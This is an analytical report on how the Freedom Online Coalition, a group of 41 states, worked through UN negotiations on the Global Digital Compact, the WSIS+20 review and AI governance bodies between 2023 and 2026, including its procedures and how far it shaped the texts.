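# The Freedom Online Coalition in the UN negotiations on the Global Digital Compact, the WSIS+20 review and AI governance

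## What the coalition is and how it acts at the United Nations

The Freedom Online Coalition is an intergovernmental group of 41 states that coordinate their diplomacy on human rights online. Fifteen governments founded it in December 2011 at a conference in The Hague, and members now come from Africa, Asia, Europe, the Americas and the Middle East, according to the Freedom Online Coalition's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The coalition's central principle is that the rights people have offline must also hold online. Members work on internet shutdowns, censorship, surveillance, disinformation and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. They issue statements, brief one another and promote shared positions in bodies such as the UN General Assembly and the Human Rights Council.

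Between 2023 and 2026, three negotiations took up much of the coalition's effort at the UN. The first produced the Global Digital Compact, a broad agreement on digital cooperation. The second was the twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS+20), and the third, which ran alongside it, created a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. The coalition entered all three with a small secretariat, a consensus rule and no formal standing of its own at the UN.

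### Members and chairs

The coalition's membership grew while the talks were under way. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council in Washington, counted 35 members in *An introduction to the Freedom Online Coalition* (2022). The coalition's 2023 submission to the compact lists 36. Iceland and South Korea joined next. Cabo Verde, Slovenia, Colombia and Armenia followed in 2024, bringing the total to 42, according to the coalition's *End of Year Report 2024* (2025). The total fell to 41 when the United States withdrew in February 2026.

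A government that wants to join has to show a good human rights record. The secretariat writes a report on the applicant, drawing on outside assessments such as Freedom House's internet freedom ratings, and existing members can then object. Taiwan takes part as an observer, so it can attend meetings but cannot vote or block a decision.

Eighteen of the 41 members also belong to the European Union. Others, including Ghana and Kenya, belong to the Group of 77 (G77), the main bloc of developing countries at the UN. Both groups coordinate positions in UN talks, so most coalition members also have partners outside the coalition to satisfy.

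The chair usually changes every year, though a government may renew its term once.

| Year | Chair | UN business |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Canada | Preparation of the coalition's input to the compact |
| 2023 | United States | Consultations on the compact |
| 2024 | Netherlands | Negotiation of the compact and its adoption in September |
| 2025 | Estonia | WSIS+20 review; talks on the AI panel and dialogue |
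| 2026 | Switzerland | First Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July |

The coalition does not always find a chair easily. When members met in Norway in June 2025, none had yet committed to chairing it in 2026, and Estonia said consensus was becoming harder to keep, according to the summary report of the coalition's *Strategy & Coordination Meeting, June 2025* (2025). Without a chair, the Steering Committee would have had to run the coalition as a group.

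### Who does what

The chair steers the coalition mainly through the Program of Action, a yearly plan of priorities and activities that it writes in consultation with the other members and the coalition's outside advisers. The *Program of Action 2026* (2025) put UN processes first: follow-up to WSIS+20, implementation of the compact and the new dialogue on AI. Any member can volunteer to lead an activity. If nobody does, the chair is responsible for it, as the Support Unit reminded governments in *FOC Steering Committee Monthly Meeting #11 2025* (2025). How much the coalition does on a given subject therefore depends a good deal on which government is chair and how many staff it can spare.

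The Steering Committee advises the chair, reviews draft statements and meets roughly once a month. Up to a third of the coalition's members may sit on it, plus the previous and the next chair. The rules provide for a secret ballot if too many governments want a seat, but in recent years too few have. For 2026, 14 seats were available, and nine governments besides Switzerland ended up on the committee. Denmark gave up its place for lack of resources.

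Global Partners Digital, an organisation in London, runs the coalition's secretariat, known as the Support Unit. Its staff take the minutes, circulate drafts, collect advice and chase governments for replies. Its funding comes from voluntary contributions, and in June 2025 the unit was asking members to commit funds earlier and for longer periods.

The coalition relies on networks of working-level diplomats in Geneva, New York, Paris and Vienna for its day-to-day diplomacy. It is weakest in New York, where the General Assembly negotiates. At a meeting in December 2024, Estonia observed that many countries had nobody in New York working on digital rights, and the United Kingdom added that many members lacked capacity even in their capitals (*FOC Steering Committee Monthly Meeting #12 2024*, 2025). A briefing or a page of ready wording may be the most useful thing the coalition can offer such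 governments.

The Steering Committee sets up task forces for a year at a time, each with a single subject and at least one concrete diplomatic goal. Outsiders may join or co-chair them. Germany and the Netherlands are the government co-chairs of the Task Force on AI and Human Rights. A task force does not speak for the coalition. The Support Unit compiled the 2023 submission to the compact from the work of several task forces, and it includes a warning that one task force's views may not be those of the full membership.

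The Advisory Network is also a separate body. Since 2018 it has brought up to 30 people at a time from civil society, business, universities and technical organisations into the coalition's work, on unpaid two-year terms. Under the *FOC Advisory Network (FOC-AN) Terms of Reference* (2026), governments can put a question to the network, or the network can volunteer advice if its members reach consensus. Governments must acknowledge the advice within two working days and consider it, but they need not follow it. On the UN Convention against Cybercrime, the coalition asked for a carefully defined scope and human rights safeguards, while the network advised governments not to sign. The FOC Advisory Network's paper on WSIS+20 carries a notice that it is not a statement on behalf of the member states.

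### From a draft to a common position

The Freedom Online Coalition's *Terms of Reference*, which members adopted in August 2023, set out the rules for statements. Any member, or the Advisory Network, can propose a topic by sending a written justification to the chair or the Support Unit. If the chair agrees, it picks a government to lead the drafting, and that government tries to produce a draft within thirty days. The chair may ask the Advisory Network for input at this stage.

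The Steering Committee then has seven days to comment. The full membership comments afterwards or, if the drafters prefer, at the same time. Once the drafters have dealt with the comments, the text goes to all members under a silence procedure, which means it passes unless a member objects in writing within a set period, normally fifteen calendar days. The Steering Committee can shorten this period to five working days. A government that objects has to explain why.

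A single objection ends the procedure. The Steering Committee may then put the matter to a secret vote, in which at least half the members must take part and two-thirds of those voting must approve. For a statement, the drafting government can instead invite members to opt in. The text then appears in the names of those that do, with a list of signatories, rather than in the coalition's name.

A statement of the whole coalition covers more states, but a signature on an opt-in statement is better evidence that a particular state actively supports the text. The silence procedure counts a government as agreeing unless it objects, even if nobody there has read the draft, while an opt-in statement requires each government to agree explicitly.

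The coalition's December 2024 statement on the future of the multistakeholder approach at the UN went through the full procedure. Canada led the drafting with help from Access Now, a digital rights organisation in the Advisory Network, and the text passed the silence procedure. In its announcement, *FOC Issues Joint Statement on the Future of the Multistakeholder Approach* (2024), the coalition described the statement as endorsed by all 42 members, which under the rules means that none of them objected in time. The coalition issued five statements by consensus that year.

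Members find it harder to agree on statements about particular countries. The rules reserve these for exceptional situations, and even then consensus often fails. At the December 2024 meeting, the Netherlands reported that consensus would be difficult to reach on a draft statement about digital repression in Venezuela. The United States argued that consensus should be a goal and not the coalition's purpose, because waiting for it made timely reactions impossible. The Netherlands wondered whether a statement with few signatories would look strong or make the coalition look divided. When members responded to internet shutdowns in Iran in February 2026, they used the opt-in route, and 26 members and one observer had signed by the time of the coalition's *FOC Steering Committee Monthly Meeting #2 2026* (2026).

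Headlines tend to attribute statements by some members to the whole coalition. In March 2025 a group of members delivered a statement on internet freedom to the Human Rights Council, and Norway's UN mission posted it under the coalition's name. The heading of the text, *Item 3* (2025), limits it to "the undersigned Members".

Much of the coalition's work on UN negotiations goes into internal papers rather than statements. Members set out priorities and suggested wording, and diplomats use what they can. The United States wrote one for multilateral negotiations during its year as chair, members wrote another for the compact in June 2024, and the Netherlands wrote one for WSIS+20. These papers can circulate without full agreement, but a joint submission to the UN needs consensus. According to the coalition's minutes, the Support Unit made that point at the June 2025 meeting in Norway, when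 Switzerland suggested a joint submission on WSIS+20.

### Acting without a seat

The coalition has no seat or vote at the UN. It submitted its 2023 contribution to the compact through an online questionnaire that was also open to companies, universities and individuals. Contributions with more weight have to come from the member states, through their national delegations, the EU or a jointly delivered statement.

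This makes the coalition's influence hard to trace. Denmark, for example, sat on the Steering Committee in 2025 and held the presidency of the Council of the EU in the second half of that year, with WSIS+20 among its priorities. Wording that Danish diplomats supported in New York that autumn could have come from their own government, the EU or a coalition paper. Members have also been wary of creating a rival process. When they planned their work on WSIS+20, the United States cautioned against adding a parallel negotiation to the one that colleagues in New York already had to manage.

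### The UN processes

The World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) met in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. It set goals for spreading access to digital technology and created a UN follow-up process that includes an annual forum in Geneva. Governments still argue over its 2005 outcome, the Tunis Agenda, when they discuss who should run the internet. The General Assembly held a ten-year review in 2015 and a twenty-year review in 2025. For the 2025 review, UN officials published an outline, the Elements Paper, in June and took comments until 15 July. A full draft and two revisions followed, and the review ended at a high-level meeting of the Assembly in December.

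The Internet Governance Forum also came out of the Tunis Agenda. The *Civil Society Joint Response ITU Submission* (2025) from ARTICLE 19, a British free-speech organisation, cites the forum's creation as one sign of WSIS's commitment to open participation. Governments, companies, engineers and campaigners have met there every year since 2006 to discuss internet policy, including in Riyadh in December 2024 and in Lillestrøm, Norway, in June 2025. They take no binding decisions. The General Assembly had given the forum only temporary mandates, the last of which ran to 2025, so its future was one of the main questions in the WSIS+20 review.

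The UN Secretary-General proposed the Global Digital Compact in 2021, and governments and others sent in their views in 2023. The first full draft appeared in April 2024, and on 22 September 2024 the General Assembly adopted the final text as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a wider agreement on international cooperation. In the compact, states promised to set up the scientific panel and the global dialogue on AI. They negotiated the details of both in 2025, and the dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026.

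### Who speaks, who sees the draft, who decides

All of these talks involved a dispute over whether to use a multistakeholder or a multilateral approach. In a multistakeholder approach, companies, civil society, academics and engineers take part alongside governments. In a multilateral approach, governments negotiate and decide, and everyone else observes or gives advice.

NETmundial+10, a meeting in São Paulo in April 2024, worked in the first way. Governments, companies, civil society, engineers and academics submitted 154 written contributions to the same open consultation, and more than 700 participants then gave their views over two days, in person or online. The resulting statement, NETmundial+10 (2024), was issued in the name of the whole meeting and does not bind states.

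The WSIS+20 review was a multilateral process in which only states could adopt the outcome, but it included consultations with other stakeholders. In June 2025 the Technical Community Coalition for Multistakeholderism, a group of internet engineering organisations, addressed a virtual session for stakeholders. Stakeholders could also read drafts, and GFMD, a network of media development organisations, proposed changes to individual paragraphs of the second revision. But in the last round, the stakeholders' online consultation took place on 8 December, before the informal consultations on the text in New York from 9 to 11 December. The Internet Society (2025) then gave a speech at the closing high-level meeting.

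The coalition wants UN practice to move towards the São Paulo model, and its December 2024 statement objected to efforts to centralise digital governance in multilateral bodies. Its own decisions are still multilateral, because advisers can propose a statement and comment on the draft, but only a member government can formally object to it ("break silence"). At the June 2025 meeting in Norway, governments and the Advisory Network discussed WSIS+20 together, but the advisers met separately while the governments discussed their common position.

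## The Global Digital Compact, 2023–2024

The Freedom Online Coalition sent its contribution to the UN in April 2023, a year before the compact had a full draft. The UN questionnaire listed seven subjects, and the coalition answered on six: connectivity, fragmentation of the internet, data protection, human rights online, misleading content and AI. Canada had commissioned the answers in 2022, while it chaired the coalition. Four working groups of governments and outside advisers prepared them. The groups dealt with AI, digital equality, internet shutdowns and relations with the technology industry.

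The groups mostly copied commitments from declarations and joint statements that members had adopted since 2014. They also added a few recommendations of their own in separate boxes, and these do not commit the full membership. The request for strong net neutrality rules, for instance, comes from the digital equality group alone. Because the groups reused agreed wording, the coalition did not have to negotiate a new position among 36 governments, but it had little to say about the compact itself, such as who should carry it out or whether the UN needed new institutions.

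### Access, shutdowns and disinformation

The coalition asked for work towards universal internet access by 2030, free access points in schools and libraries in poor areas, and training in digital skills. It accepted that governments may want to store some of their own records in their own country, but opposed restrictions on sending personal data to countries with sufficient safeguards.

The coalition wanted governments to end internet shutdowns immediately and to condemn those that conflict with human rights law. It stopped short of seeking an absolute ban, and asked governments to pass laws specifying the limited circumstances in which they may disrupt a network, within the bounds that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights sets for restricting free expression. The shutdowns group cited Access Now's count of 187 shutdowns in 35 countries in 2022.

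The coalition asked governments not to run or sponsor disinformation campaigns, and not to use the fight against false information as an excuse for silencing critics. It asked platforms to be more open about how their algorithms rank content and target advertising, and to offer users a timely appeal when removing a post or an account.

### The AI chapter

The chapter on AI restates, almost point by point, the joint statement on AI and human rights that the coalition issued in 2020. The chapter's first point is that states should oppose the use of AI for repressive and authoritarian purposes in violation of human rights law, and refrain from it themselves. They should also not interfere arbitrarily with online platforms, including those that use AI, or rely too heavily on national security to justify doing so.

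The Freedom Online Coalition said that international rules for AI should come from a multistakeholder process and be consistent "at a minimum" with human rights law. It meant this to cover every stage of an AI system's life, including design, procurement, use and certification.

Its firmest wording is about governments' own use of AI. States "shall" ensure that public-sector systems meet their human rights obligations, whereas most of the other points use only "should". Governments, and any companies or organisations working for them, should carry out due diligence and independent impact assessments, and make these transparent and participatory wherever possible. The wording on business is softer. States should encourage companies to behave responsibly, consider how domestic law could prevent harm, and act "where appropriate".

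The transparency requests deal mainly with social media. They cover the use of people's data to refine AI systems, the automated removal or downranking of posts, appeals against such decisions, and human monitoring of the systems. Another request is for better access for independent researchers, subject to privacy and intellectual property rights. The coalition also added a passage from its 2021 Helsinki Declaration opposing the use of facial recognition and mass data collection for political repression. In their boxes, the working groups go further and ask companies to prevent discriminatory training data and to open data and algorithms to governments and researchers.

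The chapter was already dated by April 2023 because the coalition had written its core before chatbots such as ChatGPT reached the public. It contains nothing specific on general-purpose models. The coalition wanted common rules on AI and broad participation in writing them, but it did not ask for a new UN body or name an institution to do the work. The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue were therefore not among its demands in 2023.

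### The argument over a larger UN role

In May 2023 the UN Secretary-General published a policy brief on the compact that proposed a Digital Cooperation Forum. The FOC Advisory Network responded that August with *FOC-AN Proactive Advice* (2023), which was much more critical than the coalition's own submission. The network objected that the brief ignored the multistakeholder model and left it unclear whether the new forum would replace the Internet Governance Forum. It also objected to organising participation around governments, business and civil society, because this gave the engineers who keep the internet running no place of their own.

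Some of the advisers' complaints were about procedure. The Secretary-General had issued the brief before anyone had analysed the written contributions, including the coalition's. The organisers had cut the thematic consultations from six hours to three, starting with the one on human rights. The advisers also disliked the choice of New York, where delegations are mostly generalists and have little experience working with outsiders. They urged member states to take a strong common position through the coalition.

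Other governments wanted the UN to do more. At a coalition briefing in Geneva in May 2024, two members of the Advisory Network said that developing countries had wanted greater UN involvement since the original WSIS talks, and that the Internet Governance Forum was a compromise with richer countries that preferred the multistakeholder approach. By their account, developing countries still argued that governments needed a new UN body where they could coordinate internet policy, and developed countries replied that such cooperation already existed. This is an opponent's summary, since one of the two speakers, Fiona Alexander of American University, had published an article in 2023 asking whether the UN was again trying to take over the internet.

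Even so, the argument has some force, because every state has a vote in the General Assembly, while an open forum favours those who can afford to attend. The FOC Advisory Network acknowledged in 2025 that lack of money is a significant barrier for civil society groups and academics, particularly in the Global South. It proposed funding them, which would widen participation but would not give Global South governments the decision-making body they wanted.

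### Working on the drafts in 2024

Coalition members held leading roles in the process. Sweden co-facilitated the compact, alongside Rwanda in 2023, and Germany and Namibia led preparations for the wider summit. These roles gave the two coalition governments access to the negotiations but limited how far they could push the coalition's views, because they had to find a text that the whole UN could accept.

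The coalition's main effort came at a meeting in Geneva on 30 and 31 May 2024, which 29 members joined in person or online. According to the coalition's summary report, *Strategy & Coordination Meeting, May 2024* (2024), the Netherlands advised against a common position on the whole compact because it covered too many subjects. It had instead drafted a paper with suggested wording on human rights and the Internet Governance Forum, for negotiators to use as they saw fit. The United Kingdom and the United States supported this approach.

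Members then discussed Rev 1, the first revision of the draft compact, in small groups. They were broadly content with its references to human rights, given how hard it is to get such wording adopted, but they wanted more explicit mentions of human rights law. They found passages on encryption and surveillance vague. They also worried that a stronger role for the Secretary-General's technology envoy could undermine WSIS and the Internet Governance Forum.

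Some members thought the proposed scientific panel for AI would be easy to agree on, while others feared that it would become politicised or duplicate existing work. The members did agree on defending the multistakeholder approach and on using the UN bodies already working on AI, such as UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union.

The Advisory Network also commented on Rev 1 in Geneva, with three main recommendations:

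- The compact should explicitly protect the multistakeholder model. At the least, it should describe the internet as "free, open, interoperable, reliable, and secure", wording the Human Rights Council had already used.
- Human rights and gender should run through every chapter. On surveillance and encryption, general references to international law should become references to human rights law.
- A multistakeholder body should monitor whether governments and others keep to the compact.

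The advisers welcomed the draft's call to refrain from shutdowns but also wanted it to recognise other forms of censorship. On AI, they asked for attention to humanitarian law and to how AI worsens existing repression.

Sweden asked for a list of paragraphs that were already good and needed defending. The United States said this mattered because, on contentious subjects, New York delegations would accept only wording that had already appeared in the General Assembly's First or Third Committee, which deal with security and human rights respectively. Members also expected bargaining in which a government might give up a phrase on human rights to win something elsewhere.

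The Netherlands revised its paper and sent it to members' capitals and their missions in Geneva and New York. There is no public record of the coalition proposing text or speaking as a group in the negotiations, and none of its five joint statements that year set out a position on the draft. In its annual report, the coalition wrote that negotiators had used its proposals and that the final text reinforced many of its principles, but it did not identify any sentence that the proposals had changed.

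The coalition's influence on the text is hard to check. For example, the call to refrain from internet shutdowns was already in Rev 1 when members met in May, so the coalition's 2024 paper cannot have put it there. The coalition's task force on shutdowns reported resisting attempts to weaken the wording. That may well have helped, but comparing drafts would not show it, because successful resistance leaves the wording unchanged.

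### What the compact delivered

After the General Assembly adopted the compact in September 2024, 22 civil society organisations and two academics and policy experts assessed it in a joint statement, which appears in ARTICLE 19's *UN: Global Digital Compact must build a truly collaborative digital future*. Judging by their description of the text, the compact met some of the coalition's 2023 requests more fully than others.

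| Subject | Coalition's 2023 request | Adopted compact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights | Apply human rights law to digital technology | States commit to apply it throughout the life cycle of digital and emerging technologies | Met |
| AI and repression | No repressive use of AI in breach of human rights law | No commitment to give up technologies incompatible with human rights | Absent |
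| Shutdowns | End them, and condemn those that breach human rights law | States commit to "refrain" from them, with no mention of legal tests such as necessity and proportionality | Weakened |
| Surveillance and encryption | Independent oversight; no arbitrary interference with encryption | Only a general reference to compliance with international law | Weakened |
| Companies | Human rights due diligence and more accountability | Due diligence included, but weak wording on accountability | Weakened |
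| Internet governance | Multistakeholder governance, with a role for the Internet Governance Forum | Explicit recognition of both | Met |
| AI institutions | No new body requested | Commitment to create the Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | Not requested |

The commitment on human rights law also covers AI, so a government that uses AI for repression would still be violating the compact. But the compact contains no express promise not to use such systems. The civil society groups pointed out that the General Assembly had recently adopted stronger wording on these systems, and that either it or the Human Rights Council had condemned shutdowns outright in earlier resolutions. Coalition members had counted on previously agreed wording as the safest thing to propose, but on these two points even that wording was not accepted.

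The passage on a proposed advisory service on digital human rights, which the UN human rights office would run, also became weaker during the talks. Coalition members had generally supported the service in May, though some thought its name suggested that different rights applied online. Civil society groups later complained about the change in Derechos Digitales' *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact*.

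The coalition did better on internet governance, where it mainly wanted to keep what already existed. The Advisory Network had feared in 2023 that a new UN forum would displace the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), but the compact recognised the need for the IGF to continue.

### Verdicts on the process

In February 2025 the Advisory Network called stakeholder engagement in the negotiations "largely performative". It described the procedures as opaque and hard to follow, even for some governments, and the final text as "largely status quo". The signatories of the civil society statement were more positive about the result, welcoming the compact's human rights framework and its support for the multistakeholder model, but they too said the process had lacked transparency and proper engagement with their contributions.

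These verdicts are not fully independent, because some of the same people and organisations were behind both. The signatories also included Global Partners Digital, which runs the coalition's secretariat, and the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law, which co-chaired the coalition's AI task force in 2024. Neither was speaking for the coalition, but both had worked closely with its governments during the talks.

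Member governments had doubts about their own coordination. In August 2024, the United States asked for a review and wanted to hear from members that also negotiated through the G77 or the EU, according to the Freedom Online Coalition's *FOC Steering Committee Monthly Meeting #8 2024* (2025). Members had already noted in May that those in the G77 might be reluctant to coordinate through the coalition. Denmark wanted work on the next negotiation to start earlier. Canada cited civil society's concerns about the compact when it proposed the December 2024 statement on the multistakeholder approach, according to the coalition's *FOC Steering Committee Monthly Meeting #10 2024* (2025).

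### The compact at the Human Rights Council

On 14 March 2025, 33 of the coalition's 42 members welcomed the compact in a statement to the Human Rights Council, citing its call for states to refrain from shutdowns and from measures that target internet access. They used stronger language than the compact, saying they "strongly condemn" deliberate shutdowns and network disruptions. Civil society had wanted the compact to use the word "condemn".

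The signatories of the Freedom Online Coalition's *Joint Statement Presented at the 58th Session* (2025) do not include Argentina, Cabo Verde, France, Ghana, Kenya, Mexico, Mongolia, Tunisia or the United States. None of the coalition's four African members signed, nor did the government that had drafted two of the coalition's five joint statements the year before. The statement gives no reasons for the absences, and a missing signature may mean only that a ministry did not reply in time.

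## The WSIS+20 review, 2025

The coalition set out its public position on the WSIS+20 review in December 2024, three months before the General Assembly fixed the rules for it. In its *Joint Statement on the Future of the Multistakeholder Approach* (2024), members objected to efforts to use the UN to centralise governance of the internet, data and AI in multilateral bodies. They warned that this could legitimise repression, slow innovation and restrict free expression, but did not name the governments they had in mind.

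Most of the requests were about procedure. Members wanted the co-facilitators to publish clear and timely information, open more of the process to accredited observers, and let outsiders comment in writing and take part in informal negotiations. They suggested a group of outside experts, balanced by region and gender, to give feedback on draft text. They also asked states to include non-government experts in their delegations and to promote the São Paulo guidelines on open consultation, which came out of NETmundial+10. Their only request about the Internet Governance Forum was for support for its "sustainability".

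In February 2025 the FOC Advisory Network went further, urging governments to seek a long-term or permanent extension of the forum, fund part of it from the UN's regular budget, and bring back the post of executive coordinator from the forum's early years. It also wanted states to carry out the Global Digital Compact through existing WSIS bodies. The advisers thought that the compact contained little that was new and that separate mechanisms would therefore duplicate work.

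The co-facilitators were the ambassadors of Albania and Kenya, Suela Janina and Ekitela Lokaale. Kenya belongs to the coalition, but its ambassador had to find a text for the whole General Assembly. In June 2025 they announced an informal multistakeholder sounding board to work from July to December, according to DotAsia, the organisation behind the .asia internet domain. The coalition had asked for such a group six months earlier, but according to its own minutes, the board came from an EU proposal. The advisers welcomed the board with reservations, because it had only a few members to digest a large volume of comments and they feared it would be used as a shortcut to replace wider consultation.

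### From Lillestrøm to New York

The Netherlands led the coalition's work on the review. It wrote a proposal paper covering digital divides, human rights and gender, internet governance, AI, information integrity and digital public infrastructure, and presented it to members in Lillestrøm on 22 June. Fourteen governments attended in person or online. They broadly welcomed the paper, but the Freedom Online Coalition's minutes show that they wanted different things from it:

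- Chile wanted the paper to concentrate on digital divides and the inclusion of women, which it saw as the core purpose of WSIS. It preferred human rights law to ethical principles as a framework for AI, because the principles had no clear limits, and asked for more on companies' duties.
- Canada found too little on data governance. It supported a permanent forum, wanted the compact brought under WSIS, and argued for pushing for stronger wording at the start of the talks.
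- Switzerland put common ground with everyone first, including the G77, and wanted to avoid a repeat of the closed negotiations on the compact.
- Australia had written a paper of its own on practical steps. It wanted the forum to be permanent and self-sustaining, but also suggested abolishing its leadership model, which Switzerland opposed.

Ghana needed more time to study the proposals. Without consensus, the paper could not become the joint submission Switzerland had suggested, so it remained an internal resource. By September it had an annex with comments and suggested wording for the zero draft, and the Support Unit again told members that neither document was an official position.

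Members returned to the subject in Tallinn on 10 October. Most of those who spoke were happy with the zero draft, especially on human rights, and members discussed whether to protect it or ask for more. Luxembourg expected the EU to defend the text and suggested that the coalition push for new proposals. Estonia, the chair, agreed, according to the minutes annexed to the Freedom Online Coalition's *FOC Strategy and Coordination Meeting and Ministerial Meeting* (2025).

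The plan's obvious weakness was that few governments were prepared to push for stronger text. The coalition had no delegation in the negotiations, and its EU members were negotiating as a bloc. Germany expected mostly to defend the draft, though it liked the Dutch proposals for stronger wording on shutdowns and multistakeholder governance. Canada, which was not bound by the EU position, also planned to defend the draft. Switzerland wanted to be ambitious at the start of the talks, and Armenia offered to support additions on the rights of the child.

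Members had more control over their own delegations, which they could choose without agreement from the rest of the UN. Sweden reported that it would include people from civil society and business, and Canada was discussing a place for Access Now. Both were responding directly to a request in the December 2024 statement.

The Netherlands also planned a call with the co-facilitators. When the second revision appeared in early December, the Netherlands arranged an online discussion for members and advisers on 5 December, four days before the final informal consultations in New York.

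### How the forum became permanent

Governments had renewed the Internet Governance Forum's temporary mandate in 2010 and 2015, according to *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document* by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. The Elements Paper of 20 June left the forum's future open. In *The WSIS+20 Elements Paper Has Been Released*, Rosas (2025) told Internet Society chapters that the co-facilitators would address the mandate in the zero draft but had given no hint of what they would decide.

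They made that choice in the United Nations' *WSIS+20 Zero Draft* (2025), which makes the forum permanent in a single sentence. Four revisions followed, on 7 November (*WSIS+20 Rev1*, 2025), 3 December, 11 December (*WSIS+20 Rev3*, 2025) and 13 December. The final text is resolution 80/173, the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025).

| Text | Mandate | Funding | Role of governments |
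|---|---|---|---|
| Elements Paper | Left to the zero draft | Not settled | Not settled |
| Zero draft | Permanent | Secretary-General to make proposals | Wider participation, especially from developing countries |
| Revision 1 | Permanent | Same | Same, with more emphasis on engaging governments |
| Revision 2 | Permanent, with a UN secretariat, staff and resources | Proposal for a mix of core UN money and voluntary contributions | Same |
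| Revision 3 | Same | Same | Forum to consider a segment for dialogue between governments and other groups |
| Revision 4 | Same | Proposal for "sustainable funding", with no mix specified | Forum to work on a segment for dialogue among governments, open to everyone |
| Resolution | Same | Same | Forum to work on a dialogue among governments, with everyone taking part |

The forum's permanent mandate stayed in the text through every round, so the late negotiations were about funding and the role of governments. The Advisory Network had wanted some regular UN funding, and for ten days in December the draft included a reference to core funding, which the fourth revision removed. The resolution still provides for appropriate staff and resources under UN budget procedures, which allows regular funding but does not guarantee it. Its provisions on the forum do not mention the executive coordinator.

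It is hard to credit the coalition with the Internet Governance Forum's permanent mandate. Its December 2024 statement had not asked for one, and members expressed support for the idea in an internal meeting, while many others called for it publicly. Participants at the co-facilitators' consultation in Lillestrøm on 25 June called for a permanent, sustainably funded forum, according to Digital Watch's *WSIS+20 Open Consultation session with Co-Facilitators*. The forum's leadership and advisory bodies repeated the request in a July letter responding to the Elements Paper (Internet Governance Forum, 2025). So did the Internet Architecture Board, a committee of senior internet engineers, according to CADE's *IAB submits input to the WSIS+20 Elements Paper*. EU governments then defended a draft that already contained the mandate. Coalition members may have helped through their national submissions,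 but the clause would probably have been included without them.

The fourth revision called the forum the "primary" multistakeholder platform for discussing internet governance, where earlier drafts had called it "unique". The coalition had used "primary" in December 2024, but the change is not clear evidence of its influence, because the General Assembly had used the word in the compact three months earlier and any delegation could have copied it from there.

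### Human rights and AI in the drafts

The zero draft contained much of what coalition members wanted on human rights. It opposed shutdowns, unlawful surveillance and online censorship, limited the use of targeted surveillance technology, and rejected "state-controlled or fragmented Internet architectures". Four weeks after the Tallinn meeting, the first revision dropped the surveillance paragraph, the mention of censorship and the rejection of state-controlled models. The drafters also returned to the compact's wording on shutdowns, which was firmer in one respect, because the zero draft had listed them as an example of "undue restrictions", which could suggest that some shutdowns are acceptable.

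The third revision restored limits on surveillance and extended them to all surveillance technologies, but the words on state-controlled models never returned. The paragraph on surveillance now cited the privacy article of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a binding treaty, instead of the Universal Declaration. The same revision dropped human rights defenders from the list of people governments should safeguard, leaving journalists, media workers and "other civil society actors". The fourth revision changed a request for the UN human rights office to help with all WSIS work into a reminder that it already does.

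The passages on companies grew, as Chile had requested in June with support from Switzerland and Luxembourg. The human rights chapter of the zero draft referred once to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. The resolution refers to them three times, twice specifically in relation to surveillance companies.

Successive drafts of the AI chapter moved away from what Chile and Costa Rica had sought. The first revision removed a paragraph on AI's possible harms, which contained the chapter's only mention of human rights. Until December, drafts "reaffirmed" the compact's approach to AI and "welcomed" the Scientific Panel. In the fourth revision, governments "note" both, a more neutral word in UN usage, but still welcome the Global Dialogue. The practical provisions are about training. UN agencies are to map their existing programmes, set up a fellowship for officials and report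 to the first dialogue in 2026. The resolution's general promise to uphold human rights law throughout the life of digital technologies still applies to AI.

### Signs of the coalition's influence

Comparing the drafts shows when wording changed, but not who asked for the change. The reference to the São Paulo guidelines is the change most likely to reflect coalition influence. All 42 members had endorsed a statement urging states to promote the guidelines. The zero draft's chapter on internet governance did not mention them, and the first revision took note of them. The reference could also have come from Brazil, which is outside the coalition and had hosted the meeting that produced the guidelines, or from the organisations that took part in that meeting, many of which were following the review.

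The surveillance paragraph is a weaker candidate. Members had praised the human rights chapter of the zero draft in October and several had promised to defend it, so they had a motive to restore what the first revision removed. But the EU and civil society had the same motive. The Netherlands was working with the Global Digital Rights Coalition for WSIS, which in July had submitted its own wording on human rights and the forum in its *Written Input to Elements Paper* (2025). Similar proposals could therefore have reached the co-facilitators by several routes.

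The coalition also organised meetings and shared information, though the effect of this work on a text is even harder to measure. In July it brought officials from the European Commission and the UN human rights office together with Wikimedia and the Internet Society at a roundtable in Geneva (Freedom Online Coalition, *WSIS+20 High-Level Event 2025*, 2025). The Support Unit reported strong outside feedback on the year's WSIS work, and the Netherlands confirmed that it had used the Advisory Network's advice in coordinating members. These are participants' own assessments, which are good evidence that the coalition was useful to its members but much weaker evidence that it changed the outcome.

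### The case for a larger role for governments

For many developing countries, the review concerned a promise made in the 2005 Tunis Agenda. States had called for enhanced cooperation so that governments could deal with international public policy on the internet on an equal footing, without running its daily technical operations. No UN body exists for that purpose. The Internet Governance Forum takes no decisions, and a UN working group on how to implement enhanced cooperation ended in 2018 without agreeing on recommendations. Governments that want such a body can reasonably regard the promise as unfulfilled.

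The Global Digital Justice Forum, an alliance of civil society groups, also objects to corporate power in multistakeholder talks. Companies are one group among several, but the largest have more money, staff and technical knowledge than most other participants, including many governments. They can help shape discussions about rules for their own products. If those discussions produce no binding rules, companies keep the freedom they already have, and so do the rich states where most of them are based. On this view, opening the talks to more participants does little for equality, and developing countries need the UN because it is one of the few places where they can outvote richer ones.

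According to UN figures in the second revision, about 94 per cent of people in high-income countries use the internet, compared with 23 per cent in low-income countries. In the resolution, governments accept that developing countries and under-represented groups need help to participate effectively in internet governance.

The coalition responded in December 2024 by calling for reform of the multistakeholder approach. Its members accepted that these processes had to evolve and proposed lower barriers to participation, better remote access, and support for participants from the Global South. The Advisory Network was less conciliatory about enhanced cooperation. In Lillestrøm, its members argued that the compact had already dealt with the subject and that governments seeking an intergovernmental model should explain what they intended. They warned that reopening the question could create more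 bureaucratic and exclusionary structures.

The coalition has a serious point about repression, since governments that censor the internet would have votes in any new UN body. But wider access to discussions would not give developing countries a decision-making body, and the statement does not explain how an open forum would restrain a powerful company.

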